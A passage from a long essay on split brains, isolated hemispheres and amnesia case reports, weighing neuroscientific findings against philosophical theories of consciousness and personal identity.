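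Most of the slowing seems to come from the isolated hemisphere's loss of connections with the thalamus and brainstem, which help to keep the cortex awake. The affected cortex was already somewhat slow before surgery, but disease does not seem to explain most of the slowing. Nor does the loss of the callosum, because the healthy hemisphere lost the same fibres and showed no significant slowing. *Integrity of Corpus Callosum Is Essential for the Cross-Hemispheric Propagation*, a study of sleep in split-brain patients, supports this interpretation. Cutting the callosum made it harder for slow waves to spread from one hemisphere to the other, but did not let one hemisphere sleep while the other stayed awake. An isolated hemisphere is therefore a poor guide to either hemisphere of a split-brain patient.

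The pattern also differed from ordinary sleep. The waves were smaller and longer, and there were no spindles, the brief bursts of faster activity that the thalamus helps to produce. Colombo and colleagues compare the waves with a kind of small, local slow wave that predicts a sleeper will report no experience on waking. They would need more than their 19 electrodes to confirm the match.

The recordings make consciousness in the isolated hemisphere less likely, but even a perfect match couldn't exclude it. In studies that woke people from non-REM sleep, sleepers reported having experienced nothing 22% to 50% of the time. In a large survey, the figure was about 70% for the deepest stage. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can also be awake and conscious despite prominent slow waves.

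### A network that stayed active

Bauer and colleagues studied the default-mode network, a group of brain regions that becomes more active when people remember, daydream or think about the future. They scanned 26 people after hemispherotomy and 24 healthy controls. All 26 had a normal network in the connected hemisphere. Only eight of the isolated hemispheres were intact enough in the relevant regions to analyse. In these, as in the controls, a region towards the back of the network was coupled with one at the front.

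In healthy people, activity in the default-mode network tends to fall when activity in certain other regions rises. These negative correlations were significantly weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Similar losses occur in unconscious patients and under anaesthesia, so Bauer and colleagues suggest that if an isolated hemisphere is conscious at all, its level of consciousness may be lower than in normal wakefulness.

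Two patients were also scanned before their operations. Each had one default-mode network across both hemispheres before surgery and two separate networks a month after. At five months, one patient's isolated hemisphere lacked the link with the front of the brain. The scans show that the pattern of coupling split, but not whether one mind became two.

Some of the signal could also have leaked across from the healthy hemisphere, because the main parts of the network lie close to the midline and the researchers blurred the images slightly to reduce noise. Leakage is unlikely to explain all of the signal, since activity in the isolated network showed no significant coupling with the other side. But the study had only eight hemispheres, so failing to find a difference from the controls is not strong evidence that there was none.

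Blauwblomme and colleagues had found working networks in the isolated hemispheres of MA and JJ, even though blood flow was only about 37% of the level in healthy children for MA and 76% for JJ. Coupling between the hemispheres was almost absent, at 0.09 in MA and 0.03 in JJ, compared with typical values of 0.50 and 0.75 for children their ages. JJ's isolated hemisphere at first seemed coupled with his cerebellum, but when the researchers removed the signal from a large vein, the apparent coupling disappeared and the networks within the hemisphere remained.

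The same group tried to measure MA's level of consciousness with a program they had trained on scans of 45 adults with severe brain injuries. Of these, 26 were minimally conscious, meaning that they sometimes followed commands or looked at moving objects, and 19 were in a vegetative state. The program gave MA's healthy hemisphere a 96% probability of belonging to the minimally conscious group and his isolated hemisphere a 65% probability. Because the program could only sort scans into these two groups, it classified the healthy hemisphere as minimally conscious even though MA was an awake high-school student. Its figures are therefore not probabilities that either hemisphere was conscious.

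### How both findings can be true

A hemisphere can have an active default-mode network and sleep-like waves at the same time. The slow waves in Colombo's study each lasted between half a second and two seconds, whereas Bauer and colleagues measured changes in blood oxygen that took roughly 12 to 110 seconds to rise and fall. Two regions can therefore become more and less active together over the course of a minute while both are producing slow waves. This also happens in healthy people, whose default-mode networks can remain coupled in deep sleep.

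The loss of negative correlations fits this account, and rodent research has linked unusually strong coupling in the default-mode network with slow waves. But neither group recorded both signals in the same patients. Colombo's patients were all children and Bauer's were mostly adults, many scanned long after surgery, so it remains an assumption that the two studies describe the same state.

Bauer and colleagues consider activity in the default-mode network necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Even its necessity is doubtful, since people can have vivid experiences while psychedelic drugs disrupt the network. Slow waves are better evidence, because they predict whether sleepers will report a dream. But researchers established that link in people with connected hemispheres who could speak when they woke. Researchers can't wake an isolated hemisphere and question it, so they can't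 check whether the link holds there.

Both groups suggest stimulating the isolated cortex with a magnetic pulse and measuring how complex its response is. This would be a more sensitive test, since it can detect consciousness in some people despite strong slow waves, but researchers also had to validate it on people who could report their experiences. In patients whose isolated hemisphere still has a nerve connection from the nose, experimenters could test whether it responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar smells. A difference would show that the hemisphere still processes smells, but a brain may be able to do that without feeling anything.

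McMahan's account has a problem even if the isolated hemisphere has no experiences. The hemisphere may be in much the same condition as those of his patient with the broken brainstem switch, who he thinks still exists although nobody can wake her. If it keeps the capacity for consciousness, his rule against branching seems to imply that the surgical patient ceased to exist in the operation, although she wakes up and recognises her family. McMahan could reply that a hemisphere diseased enough to need the operation has already lost that capacity. But then her survival would depend on how badly damaged the disconnected hemisphere was, which seems irrelevant to whether she is the person who went into surgery.

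## How many subjects a split brain contains

Long before surgeons first cut a person's corpus callosum to treat epilepsy, scholars disagreed about what this would do to the self. In 1860 the psychologist Gustav Fechner predicted that it would turn one self into two, as a worm cut in half becomes two living worms. William McDougall, a British psychologist who believed in something like a soul, expected his own consciousness to stay whole. To prove it, he asked the physiologist Charles Sherrington to cut his callosum if he ever became incurably ill. Schechter (2018) reports in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* that nobody took up the offer.

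Many people have since had the operation, but the question is still open. In 2020 de Haan and colleagues agreed, despite their differing views, that the evidence could not yet show whether a split brain contains one first-person perspective or two. Better tests may help, but researchers could agree about every test score and still disagree about how many subjects produced the scores.

### Nagel's five interpretations

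Nagel (1971), *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, was the first philosophical article devoted to split-brain patients. Nagel considered five ways of counting the minds in a split brain and rejected them all. Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, summarises Nagel's reasons.

Nagel argues against the view that the patient has one mind, in the left hemisphere, and that the right hemisphere is an automaton that responds without awareness. If the left hemisphere stopped working, he says, the patient could still find a named object with his left hand and smile at a picture, and nobody would deny that he was conscious. *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* adds that if only the hemisphere that speaks were conscious, as scientists such as John Eccles held, babies and people who have lost their speech would not be conscious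 either.

A more cautious version allows the right hemisphere some conscious experiences but denies that they add up to a mind. The same thought experiment counts against this version, and so does the coordination among the right hemisphere's activities. It can take in a word, work out what the object it names should feel like, search for that object by touch and stop when the hand finds it. Experiences that belonged to no mind could hardly produce such coordinated behavior.

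If the right hemisphere has a mind, the patient seems to have two minds, only one of which can talk. Nagel objects that the patient's everyday behaviour is too well integrated to come from two separate minds.

Perhaps, then, the patient has a single mind that uses both hemispheres but is less integrated than other minds. Nagel could not see what it would be like to have such a mind. In the experiments, it would have to attend to two tasks at once while each went on as if the other did not exist. People normally assume that a single mind experiences together whatever it is experiencing at a given moment.

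The last possibility is that the patient has one mind most of the time and two during the experiments. Nagel found this implausible because flashing two words on a screen does not change the brain's structure. Some later philosophers have suggested that demanding tasks temporarily divide the patient's stream of consciousness. Bayne replies that difficult tasks don't divide other people's consciousness, but this reply is weak because other people have a corpus callosum to keep it unified. Defenders of this view still need to explain how a second mind could appear and disappear so easily.

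Nagel found it impossible to interpret split-brain cases "in terms of a countable number of minds" (quoted in Salisbury 2023, *The Unity of Consciousness and the First-Person Perspective*). He blamed the ordinary idea of a person, according to which there is always a single subject. On his view, people with intact brains are also integrated systems, only better integrated than split-brain patients. Parfit came to a similar conclusion, according to the abstract of *Split Brains*.

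There may be no definite number of subjects in a split brain, just as there is no definite number of lakes when drought has almost divided one in two. Someone who knows the depth of the water at every point has not missed a further fact about how many lakes there are. But many people find this hard to accept about minds, because it seems that there must be a definite answer to whether anyone else in the patient's head is having experiences. Nagel's argument also depends on rejecting five interpretations, so it fails if he was wrong to reject even one. Later philosophers have tried to defend most of them.

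### Two minds, and when there came to be two

Roger Sperry argued in the 1960s that each disconnected hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness. Koch agrees and describes the result as "two conscious minds in one skull". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prominent neuropsychologists have often assumed something similar, while most philosophers seem to have resisted it.

Supporters usually explain the patients' normal behaviour by saying that the two minds have nearly the same experiences, since outside the laboratory both hemispheres see the whole scene. Bayne doubts that this is enough. The two minds would still differ in their thoughts and moods, and even identical experiences can lead to different actions if one hemisphere notices or cares about different things. This objection is partly convincing, but after the two minds have shared a body for decades, their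 differences might be too small to notice.

Bayne has better evidence in a patient known as N.G. She could not match a pattern she felt with her right hand to one she saw on the left, but she could match one she felt with her left hand to one she saw on the right, although the two patterns had gone to different hemispheres. She could not have made that comparison if she had two streams of consciousness isolated from each other.

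However, N.G. may be unusual. Schechter thinks several other patients have two minds but does not think N.G. does, because her hemispheres have always seemed less independent. She is also the patient whose brain scan showed networks still spanning both hemispheres four decades after a complete commissurotomy. Her case is good evidence that not every split brain contains two minds, but it is little evidence about patients who fail such tests in both directions.

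If a split brain contains two minds, either the operation created the second or both were there before it. In 1844 the physician Arthur Wigan argued that everyone has two minds. He pointed to people who had lost almost an entire hemisphere and still managed reasonably well, which he thought nobody could do with half a mind. In *Brain Bisection and Personal Identity*, Puccetti (1973) used the split-brain experiments to question the customary belief that each human being has a single mind. He argued that the operation reveals two minds that were there all along. Cutting fibres only removes connections, so it is hard to see how it could add a mind.

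Each half of Fechner's worm can live alone after the cut, but nobody thinks the uncut worm was already two worms. A hemisphere may likewise be able to support a mind of its own without doing so while it is part of a larger system. Puccetti's reasoning also seems to imply far too many minds. People can lose any one of many small pieces of cortex and remain conscious, so by the same argument, whatever would remain of the brain after each possible loss must already have had its own mind.

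A brain that has lost a pea-sized piece still contains nearly everything a mind needs, so a defender could not use that feature to show that a hemisphere is special. De Haan and colleagues mention people who use this argument in the opposite direction, rejecting two minds in patients because they think it would imply two minds in everyone. The worm example supports Sperry's view against them by showing how there could be two minds after the cut and only one before it.

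### Consciousness that changes sides

Bayne thinks a split brain has only one stream of consciousness, which moves between the hemispheres. He takes this switch model from Jerre Levy, one of the researchers who showed patients pictures made of two half-faces. In these and similar experiments with shapes and words, patients gave a single answer on the vast majority of trials. The hemisphere that did not answer gave no sign of having seen anything. If the right hemisphere chose a face, the patient did not frown or say anything to suggest that the left hemisphere disagreed.

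Levy first assumed that each hemisphere consciously saw its own half. She changed her mind because, if there were two observers who had seen different faces, they should sometimes object to each other's answers. On the switch model, consciousness follows attention from one hemisphere to the other and is mostly present in only one at a time. In the key-ring test, the patient may be conscious of "key" or of "ring", but never of both at once, so the patient's consciousness is phenomenally unified at every moment.

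Other experiments fit this model. Teng and Sperry asked six patients to report items shown on the left, the right or both sides. The patients could report items from either side alone, but they often missed those on one side when items appeared on both. Another group concluded in 1994 that disconnected hemispheres seemed unable to select actions independently at the same time. The hemispheres still seem to compete for some shared resource, which might determine where consciousness goes.

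One would expect patients to notice such sudden changes. People shown a different picture in each eye usually see the pictures alternate and can say so. Bayne replies that switches may be rare outside the laboratory, and that brain damage can leave patients unaware of its effects. He cites patients with unilateral neglect, who ignore one side of space. When they imagined standing in Milan's cathedral square with their backs to the cathedral, they left out the buildings on the left. When they imagined facing it from the other end, they described those buildings and left out the ones they had just named. They showed no concern about the contradiction. These cases show that people can overlook large gaps in experience, but Bayne admits that he cannot fully explain why split-brain patients would.

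Lövgren (2025) makes a more serious objection in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*. In the key-ring test, the patient uses both words intelligently, one in speech and the other in choosing an object with her left hand. By ordinary standards, this is evidence that she consciously saw each word. Lövgren contrasts her with people with blindsight, who can guess correctly about things they say they cannot see. A thirsty patient with blindsight could say where an object was but did not reach for it, even though it was a glass of water. The split-brain patient, by contrast, uses what she saw to achieve a goal.

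Bayne could reply that the patient was conscious of the two words in turn. Lövgren answers that experiences so close together would normally be unified, and these are not. But that concerns unity over time, and Bayne claims only that consciousness is unified *at a time*. The model is harder to defend when patients do two things at once, such as remembering a different sequence of patterns on each side. Bayne would have to treat one of these memories as unconscious or suppose that consciousness switches fast enough to maintain both. If the switching can be arbitrarily fast, the model is hard to distinguish from one with two simultaneous streams.

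### Streams that overlap

Suppose a patient sees "key" with her right hemisphere and "ring" with her left, and is nervous about the test. The emotion depends partly on structures that the surgeon did not divide. She might feel nervous while seeing "key" and while seeing "ring", without ever seeing the two words together. Philosophers call this partial unity, in which two experiences are each phenomenally unified with a third but not with each other.

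Michael Lockwood developed the idea of partial unity in 1989, and Bayne finds hints of it in Sperry's later papers. It fits the test results better than two completely separate streams do, since emotions and rough positions seem to reach both hemispheres while words and shapes mostly do not. Bayne accepts this but doubts that partial unity makes sense. He says people can easily suppose that a bat has experiences, even though they cannot imagine them, but he finds it hard even to suppose that there is something it is like to be partially unified. If the nervousness is experienced together with each word, it seems that the words must be experienced together too.

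Salisbury replies that people should not trust introspection to reveal the structure of every possible consciousness. Any two experiences that someone can compare by introspection are already together in her mind, so introspection could never reveal a case of partial unity. Other relations behave as partial unity requires. For example, a kitchen can be next to both a hall and a garage that are not next to each other. This makes the apparent contradiction less obvious, though it does not prove that felt togetherness works the same way.

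It is harder to say how partial unity would differ from two streams that each contain an identical feeling of nervousness, since the patient would say and do the same things in either case. As with the pain the Hogan twins might share, the answer may depend on whether the feeling occurs in an undivided structure deep in the brain or separately in each hemisphere's cortex.

Salisbury thinks partially unified patients do not always have a definite whole number of minds. She treats counting subjects as a tool, so a patient can count as one for some purposes and two for others. A nurse who asks whether the patient is in pain needs one answer, while an experimenter may predict the results better by treating the hemispheres separately. Salisbury accepts much of Nagel's conclusion but not his worry that it undermines the idea of a person. Her view will not satisfy anyone who thinks a second subject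 either exists in the patient's head or does not, whatever the purpose of counting.

### Two subjects who are one person

Schechter starts from three claims that cannot all be true:

- A split-brain patient has two minds.
- A split-brain patient is one person.
- Each person has exactly one mind.

Most philosophers keep the rule of one mind per person and give up one of the other claims. Schechter argues that split-brain patients are an exception to the rule. She calls the subjects associated with the right and left hemispheres R and L. She argues that each hemisphere supports conscious experiences, which are unified within each hemisphere but not between them.

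One of Sperry's 1968 experiments shows why she thinks there are two minds. A dollar sign appeared on the patient's left and a question mark on his right. He said he had seen a question mark. Then, with his eyes closed, he drew a dollar sign with his left hand. When the experimenter asked what he had drawn, he said without hesitation, "a question mark". He corrected himself only when he opened his eyes and saw the drawing.

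The dollar sign influenced what he said only after his hand had drawn it and his eyes had seen the drawing. Schechter calls this indirect interaction. In an ordinary mind, an intention to draw something can affect speech directly, without the person looking at the drawing. She argues that R and L count as two thinkers because their states interact mostly indirectly. She rejects Puccetti's conclusion about everyone else because an intact callosum provides a great deal of direct interaction.

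The main objection is that the structures below the cortex still connect the hemispheres directly. Schechter accepts that they do, and that R and L are not completely separate beings. She argues that this connection is too limited to make them one thinker, and that it is not the main reason patients behave normally. She applies her claim only to the patients P.S., V.P., J.W. and L.B., and probably C.K., but thinks L.B. is less clearly divided than P.S. or J.W.

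Schechter counts only one person because R and L do not relate to each other as people do. She argues that each can think about itself as "I", but neither recognises the other as someone else or can tell itself apart from the other. Both identify with the same human being. A patient may complain that her left hand is unbuttoning the shirt she is trying to button, but she knows the hand is hers. Schechter thinks a person needs a kind of self-consciousness that makes it possible to deal with others as persons, for example by making a promise and being held to it, and that R and L can do this only together, as one human being.

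Schechter's account reconciles the experiments with the way patients and their families talk, but it makes personhood depend on how subjects understand themselves. R and L might become two people if they learned to tell each other apart, even if nothing else about their experiences changed. And if R can suffer when L does not, there are two beings whose suffering matters morally, whether or not they make up one person. The account is more plausible if one accepts this and treats the number of persons and the number of subjects as separate questions. The patient could then be the same person before and after surgery, but with two subjects afterward instead of one.

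Schechter also replies to those who would rather stop counting subjects. She grants that patients fall between an ordinary thinker and two thinkers in one body. But she suspects that people cannot avoid taking sides. Someone describing the drawing experiment will tend to think either that the patient was wrong about what he had drawn, or that one subject drew it and another answered. She also worries that people who declare the question meaningless stop paying attention to the details. She acknowledges that this is a reason to keep looking for an answer but does not show that there is one.

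### Integrated information theory and the sudden split

A theory of what makes brain activity conscious might settle how many subjects a split brain contains. The clearest prediction comes from integrated information theory, which Tononi (2004) presented in *An information integration theory of consciousness*. It holds that a system is conscious to the extent that it can integrate information. A digital camera's sensor can enter a huge number of states, but each of its light detectors works independently. Cutting the sensor into separate detectors would not change how they respond. The sensor therefore integrates no information, and the theory implies that it is not conscious.

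Tononi measures integration by a quantity called Φ (phi), which one can calculate for any set of connected elements:

1. Divide the set into two parts, A and B.
2. Make A send out random signals and measure, in bits, how varied the effects on B are. Do the same from B to A, and add the two results.
3. Repeat this for every way of dividing the set, and find the division across which the parts affect each other least, allowing for their size. The sum for that division is Φ.

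Φ is therefore the strength of the weakest link in the set. Tononi calls a set a complex if its Φ is above zero and no larger set containing it has a higher Φ. He identifies complexes with subjects of experience.

*An information integration theory of consciousness* presents a simple model of a split brain with 16 elements, eight in each "hemisphere", and connections between the two groups that represent the callosum. One more element, which represents the structures below the cortex, sends signals to all the others. With the callosum intact, the 16 elements form one complex with a Φ of 72 bits. Cutting the callosum leaves two complexes of eight elements, each with a Φ of 61 bits. The two new values do not add up to 72 because Φ measures a complex's weakest link, not a total that the halves divide between them.

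The extra element still links the two halves, but only weakly. Even before the cut, adding it to the other 16 gives a set with a Φ of only 10 bits. In this early version of the theory, complexes can overlap, so after the cut a large complex with a low Φ also includes both hemispheres. Taken literally, that would be a third subject with very little consciousness. Later versions add an exclusion rule, under which only the set with the highest Φ among overlapping sets is conscious. The rule also blocks Puccetti's argument, because a hemisphere inside an intact brain is part of a larger set with a higher Φ.

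The exclusion rule implies that a mind would split suddenly, with no stage of partial unity. Suppose the model's callosum were cut one fibre at a time, and each half had a Φ of 61 bits throughout. The value for the whole would start at 72 bits and fall. At 62 bits, it would still be higher than the value for either half, so there would be one subject. At 60 bits, there would be two. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch predict that if traffic across a person's callosum gradually decreased, a tiny further change would at some point turn a single experience into two separate minds.

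In a 2026 abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Koch argued that the German patients support this conjecture. He thinks the patients with complete cuts have two minds and BT, who kept about 1 cm of the splenium, has one. The location of BT's remaining fibres also fits the theory, because the splenium connects the two sides of the brain at the back, and supporters of the theory think that everyday experience occurs in a region towards the back of the cortex, where neurons form grid-like maps.

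BT's case is consistent with the prediction but does not test its distinctive claim, that the split is sudden. Any theory on which one mind needs enough communication between the hemispheres could also explain the case, if BT has enough. To show a sudden split, researchers would need to find the point at which removing a few more fibres turns one mind into two, and BT's case provides evidence from only one side of that point. He was also tested years after surgery. If his brain reorganised in that time, he might have had two minds for a while and then one again, and the tests would have missed the change.

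No one has measured Φ in a patient either. Even a set of 16 elements has 32,767 divisions to check, and the number roughly doubles with each added element, so the calculation is impossible for a whole brain. Koch, like other researchers, infers the number of minds from the patients' behaviour and brain scans.

### Other theories of consciousness

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available for speech, memory and planning. De Haan and colleagues and an Oxford University Press publication both hold that this theory and integrated information theory imply two conscious agents when the hemispheres can no longer communicate on a large scale. Each hemisphere would then have its own workspace.

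Behavioural tests bear directly on the theory because it ties consciousness to how the brain uses information, but the results don't fit two cleanly separate workspaces. Bayne points out that L.B. could name things on his left but could not compare them with things on his right, while N.G. could make such comparisons but not name things on her left. DDC, the patient in the Amsterdam experiments, could report shapes on either side but not compare them across the midline. A supporter of the theory can say that a little information leaks between two workspaces, or that one workspace has become partly divided. The second answer raises Nagel's difficulty again, since it is unclear how many subjects a partly divided workspace has.

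Recurrent processing theory, associated with Victor Lamme, holds that a sight becomes conscious when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, whether or not the person can report it. The visual areas in each hemisphere can still do this after a callosotomy, so patients should see both pictures consciously. This counts against the automaton interpretation and the switch model. But the theory does not explain what makes two sights belong to one subject. Lamme, who worked on the Amsterdam study, favours one subject with split perception, but someone else could accept his theory and count two subjects.

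Some researchers, including the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, challenge the usual focus on the cortex and think that consciousness begins below it (Cottier, 2026, *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*). Part of their evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without a cortex. Doctors often classify these children as vegetative, but they seem conscious to some researchers. Almost all neuroscientists agree that damage to certain parts of the brainstem removes consciousness. They disagree about whether these parts only keep the cortex running or can sustain basic experience alone.

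If they can, the surgeon leaves the source of consciousness undivided, and we would naturally expect one subject whose cortex supplies it with unconnected contents. Bayne uses a version of this idea to explain how one stream could move between hemispheres. Koch instead thinks the deep structures enable experience without supplying its content, and Tononi compares the brainstem's reticular formation to an external switch. But even if Solms is right, there might be more than one subject, because one source of wakefulness might sustain two streams of experience.

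Researchers therefore cannot yet use theories of consciousness to count the subjects in a split brain. De Haan and colleagues point out that if a split brain turns out to have a unified consciousness, this may count against both integrated information theory and global workspace theory. Researchers who use split-brain patients to test these theories cannot also use the theories to determine how many minds the patients have.

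### A test of private choices

In most split-brain experiments, the experimenter chooses what each hemisphere sees. The results show where information goes, but two subjects who share information can give the same answers as one. Testing whether the hemispheres make decisions separately would reveal more. An experimenter could first train a computer to recognize each hemisphere's activity patterns, using trials in which the patient is told which of four things to imagine, such as a face, a house, a tool or an animal. The patient would then silently choose one of the four, and the computer would try to identify the choice twice, once from activity in the left hemisphere and once from activity in the right.

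Suppose the patient makes 20 choices. If two subjects choose independently and have no favourites, whatever one chooses, the other has a one in four chance of choosing the same. The expected number of matches is

20 × 1/4 = 5.

If one subject makes a single choice that appears in both hemispheres, and the computer makes no mistakes, there will be 20 matches. Two independent choosers would produce ten or more matches only about 1.4% of the time, so the two possibilities look easy to tell apart.

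In practice, the two match rates would be closer. The two hemispheres belonged to one connected brain for years and may have kept the same habits. If both choose the face 70% of the time and each of the other three options 10% of the time, the chance of a match is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%. If there is only one chooser, the computer's mistakes would lower the match rate. If it identifies the choice correctly 80% of the time in each hemisphere, and its errors are independent and spread evenly over the other options, the chance of a match is about 65%.

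| Who is choosing | Chance of a match | Expected matches in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two subjects with no favourites | 25% | 5 |
| Two subjects with the same strong favourite | 52% | 10.4 |
| One subject, with 80% accurate decoding | 65% | 13.1 |
| One subject, with perfect decoding | 100% | 20 |

A score of 12 could easily come from either of the two middle cases. Experimenters could correct for stable favourites by comparing the left hemisphere's choice on each trial with the right hemisphere's choices on other trials. If the hemispheres match no more often on the same trial than on different ones, shared habits are enough to explain the matches. This comparison would not correct for habits that change from trial to trial, such as avoiding the last thing chosen. Changing the options each time would be better, because there would be no familiar favourite.

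Signals between the hemispheres are harder to exclude. One hemisphere might choose first and influence the other by cross-cueing or through connections below the cortex. With only four options, two bits of information would be enough to copy the choice. A high score could therefore mean either that a single subject chose or that one subject followed another. Recording eye movements and muscle activity would help detect cross-cueing, but not signals inside the brain.

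A low score would be ambiguous too. If a single subject formed the image using only the left hemisphere, the computer would read noise from the right, and the two results would match about five times in 20. Researchers would need evidence that each hemisphere had made a choice. After each trial, they could ask the patient to name the choice aloud and to point to it with the left hand, hidden from view. They could then check whether each response agreed with the recording from the hemisphere that mainly controls that response.

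If both answers reliably agreed with the recordings but matched each other only about a quarter of the time, it would be very hard to argue that one subject had made a single choice. Bayne might still say that consciousness had switched from one hemisphere to the other, and Schechter would still count one person. But the patient would have made two decisions in answer to one question, and anyone who counts only one subject would have to explain how she did so without knowing it.

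## Case reports of lost memory, changed character and disowned limbs

Philosophers disagree about how many subjects a split brain contains, but most agree that the patient is the same person after the operation. Other brain injuries make this less obvious. They can erase a patient's memories, change her character, or leave her believing that her own arm belongs to someone else. Researchers cannot cause such injuries to study them, so most of the evidence comes from reports on single patients.

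If even one patient clearly lacks a capacity and manages without it, then not everybody needs that capacity, no matter how many other patients fail without it. But a single case cannot show how common a pattern is, especially since doctors tend to write up the patients who surprise them. A single case also cannot refute a theory of persistence without a further assumption. A woman's amnesia disproves the claim that people must remember their past in order to persist only if we already accept that she is the person whose past it was.

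### Lives without remembered events

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory, which lets people relive events, from semantic memory, which stores facts. Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., lost the ability to form new memories of either kind. He had had epilepsy since he was ten, and in 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. The seizures eased, but H.M. could now retain new information for only about 30 seconds, as *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* explains. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* reports that he no longer recognised the hospital staff and had forgotten that his favourite uncle had died three years before. His personality and general knowledge seemed intact, and he could still learn new motor skills.

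K.C. lost even more of his past. A motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain and damaged several other regions. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that he could not relive any event from his life or imagine one in his future, though he kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident, including facts about himself. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, K.C. thought for 15 seconds, said he didn't know, and described his state of mind as "Blank, I guess." But he still understood what time is. When he was asked in another interview whether he could change the future, he answered, "Yes. By doing different things."

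The simple memory theory that Reid attacked has strange implications for both men. H.M. could still remember some of his early life, so the theory implies that he was the same person as the boy he remembered but not the man who had eaten breakfast that morning. K.C. remembered no events at all, so it implies that the young man on the motorcycle ceased to exist in 1981, and that no one after him existed for longer than a short-term memory lasts. A defender of the theory could accept this, but researchers later asked K.C.'s mother to rate his personality before and after the accident, which makes sense only if one man had both personalities.

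While K.C. was awake, he could remember the last few moments, so a chain of overlapping memories ran through his day. The chain ended when he fell asleep, because in the morning he remembered nothing from the night before. If personal identity depended only on such chains, he would have been a new person every day.

Parfit thought that other psychological connections might preserve someone through complete amnesia, and K.C.'s case is a good test of that idea. From one day to the next he kept his language, skills, good manners and a large stock of beliefs, so he should easily have met Parfit's threshold. It is less clear that he met it on the day of the accident, because his character also changed from outgoing and thrill-seeking to tranquil and reserved. Mainly his intelligence, language and knowledge of facts survived. Few people would say that these make them who they are, and millions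 of others shared much of K.C.'s knowledge.

A defender of psychological continuity can reply that the origin of the knowledge is what matters. K.C. knew his facts because the young man on the motorcycle had learned them, and no stranger's knowledge had that history. The reply is good, but it makes the theory depend heavily on the brain that stored the facts. McMahan can explain the case more simply, since the brain regions that sustained K.C.'s consciousness kept working.

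Zasetsky, a Soviet soldier with a severe head wound, seems to have kept even less. According to *Sameness and the self*, by the psychologist Stanley Klein, he lost most of his personal memories and much of his general knowledge, had trouble locating parts of his own body, and said he had no clear idea of his values or goals. Yet his losses distressed him, and he struggled to relearn reading and writing. Klein argues that he never stopped feeling like the same person. He evidently still had goals, even if he could not list them, and Parfit could count his persistence as a psychological connection over time, because someone who keeps working at a difficult task is carrying out an earlier intention.

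### Knowing one's own character

Defenders of psychological continuity rely heavily on character when memory fails. But people seem to learn what they are like by remembering what they have done, so a patient with severe amnesia might have no idea of her own character. Researchers have tested this by asking patients to rate how well adjectives describe them.

*Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reviews the case of W.J., a student who temporarily lost her memories of the previous six months, including her first semester at university, after a head injury. Five days after the injury, she rated what she had been like at university. Her ratings agreed with those she gave three weeks later, when her memories had returned, and were only weakly related to her ratings of herself at high school.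 She had kept her factual knowledge about herself, so she could know what she was like without recalling any examples.

More surprisingly, when K.C. rated his own personality more than ten years after his accident, his ratings were much like his mother's ratings of his current personality, not of his earlier one. He had somehow learned about his new character without remembering anything he had done since acquiring it.

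Klein and his colleagues tested D.B., a man in his late seventies whose brain had gone without oxygen during a cardiac arrest. D.B. could not recall anything he had ever done. He did not know what year he was born and thought the British had discovered America in 1812. But he rated his own traits consistently on two occasions, and his ratings agreed with his daughter's ratings of him about as well as one would expect from a healthy man of his age. He could not rate his daughter's traits accurately.

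Klein concludes that the brain stores knowledge of one's own traits separately from other facts, and that this knowledge is unusually resistant to damage. Juskenaite and colleagues suggest that D.B. may have described himself without using stored knowledge. To decide whether he was independent, he could imagine facing a problem and notice whether he felt inclined to ask for help. This would explain why he could describe himself but not his daughter, whose inclinations he could not feel. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing someone whose personality had just changed, before she had time to learn about the change, but Juskenaite and colleagues knew of no such study.

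K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease, fits Klein's explanation better. Her description of herself did not match her current behaviour, as judged by her daughter and her caregiver, but it did match what her daughter and son-in-law said she had been like before. If she had worked out her traits by consulting her present inclinations, she should have described her present self. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes the contrast with K.C. to semantic memory, which still worked well enough in him to update what he knew about himself, but not in her.

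Klein wrote in 2014 that he had yet to find any group of patients who could not reliably report their own traits. Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory*, have since described S.G., who lost memories of his past after his brain did not get enough oxygen. He was less certain than other people about his own traits. People usually recognise words better after considering them in relation to themselves, but S.G. did not. His uncertainty does not show that he was wrong about his traits, but his case is a reason to doubt that knowledge of one's own character always survives amnesia unharmed.

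The cases of W.J., K.C. and D.B. refute the claim that people need episodic memories to know what they are like. They do not show that a person's character survives, because K.C. accurately described a character he had not always had. When Klein asked D.B. whether he felt like the same person as before his heart attack, D.B. said "well not really", because of his memory problems, but added that of course he had lived a long life. Klein reasonably infers that the feeling of having a past does not depend on recalling it. But this feeling does not prove that a person has persisted, because Parfit's Replica would feel that he had lived a long life a minute after the machine made him.

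### Patients who keep waking up

Some people with amnesia lose even the feeling that they were conscious a moment ago. A brain infection destroyed Clive Wearing's memory, and he repeatedly wrote "I am now awake" in his diary. *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiences in two men and a woman whose immune systems had attacked their brains and inflamed the hippocampus on both sides. One of the men felt that he had just woken from a three-minute nap. The woman said, "I feel like I'm re-existing today." None of them had been asleep, and all three could hold a conversation and describe what was happening around them.

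Servais and colleagues suggest that these patients' brains fail to connect each conscious moment with the one before. If so, the cases are a problem for the view that a person lasts only as long as their stream of consciousness, because it implies that a new subject replaced Wearing many times a day. Dainton can avoid this result by appealing to the capacity for experience, which the patients never lost.

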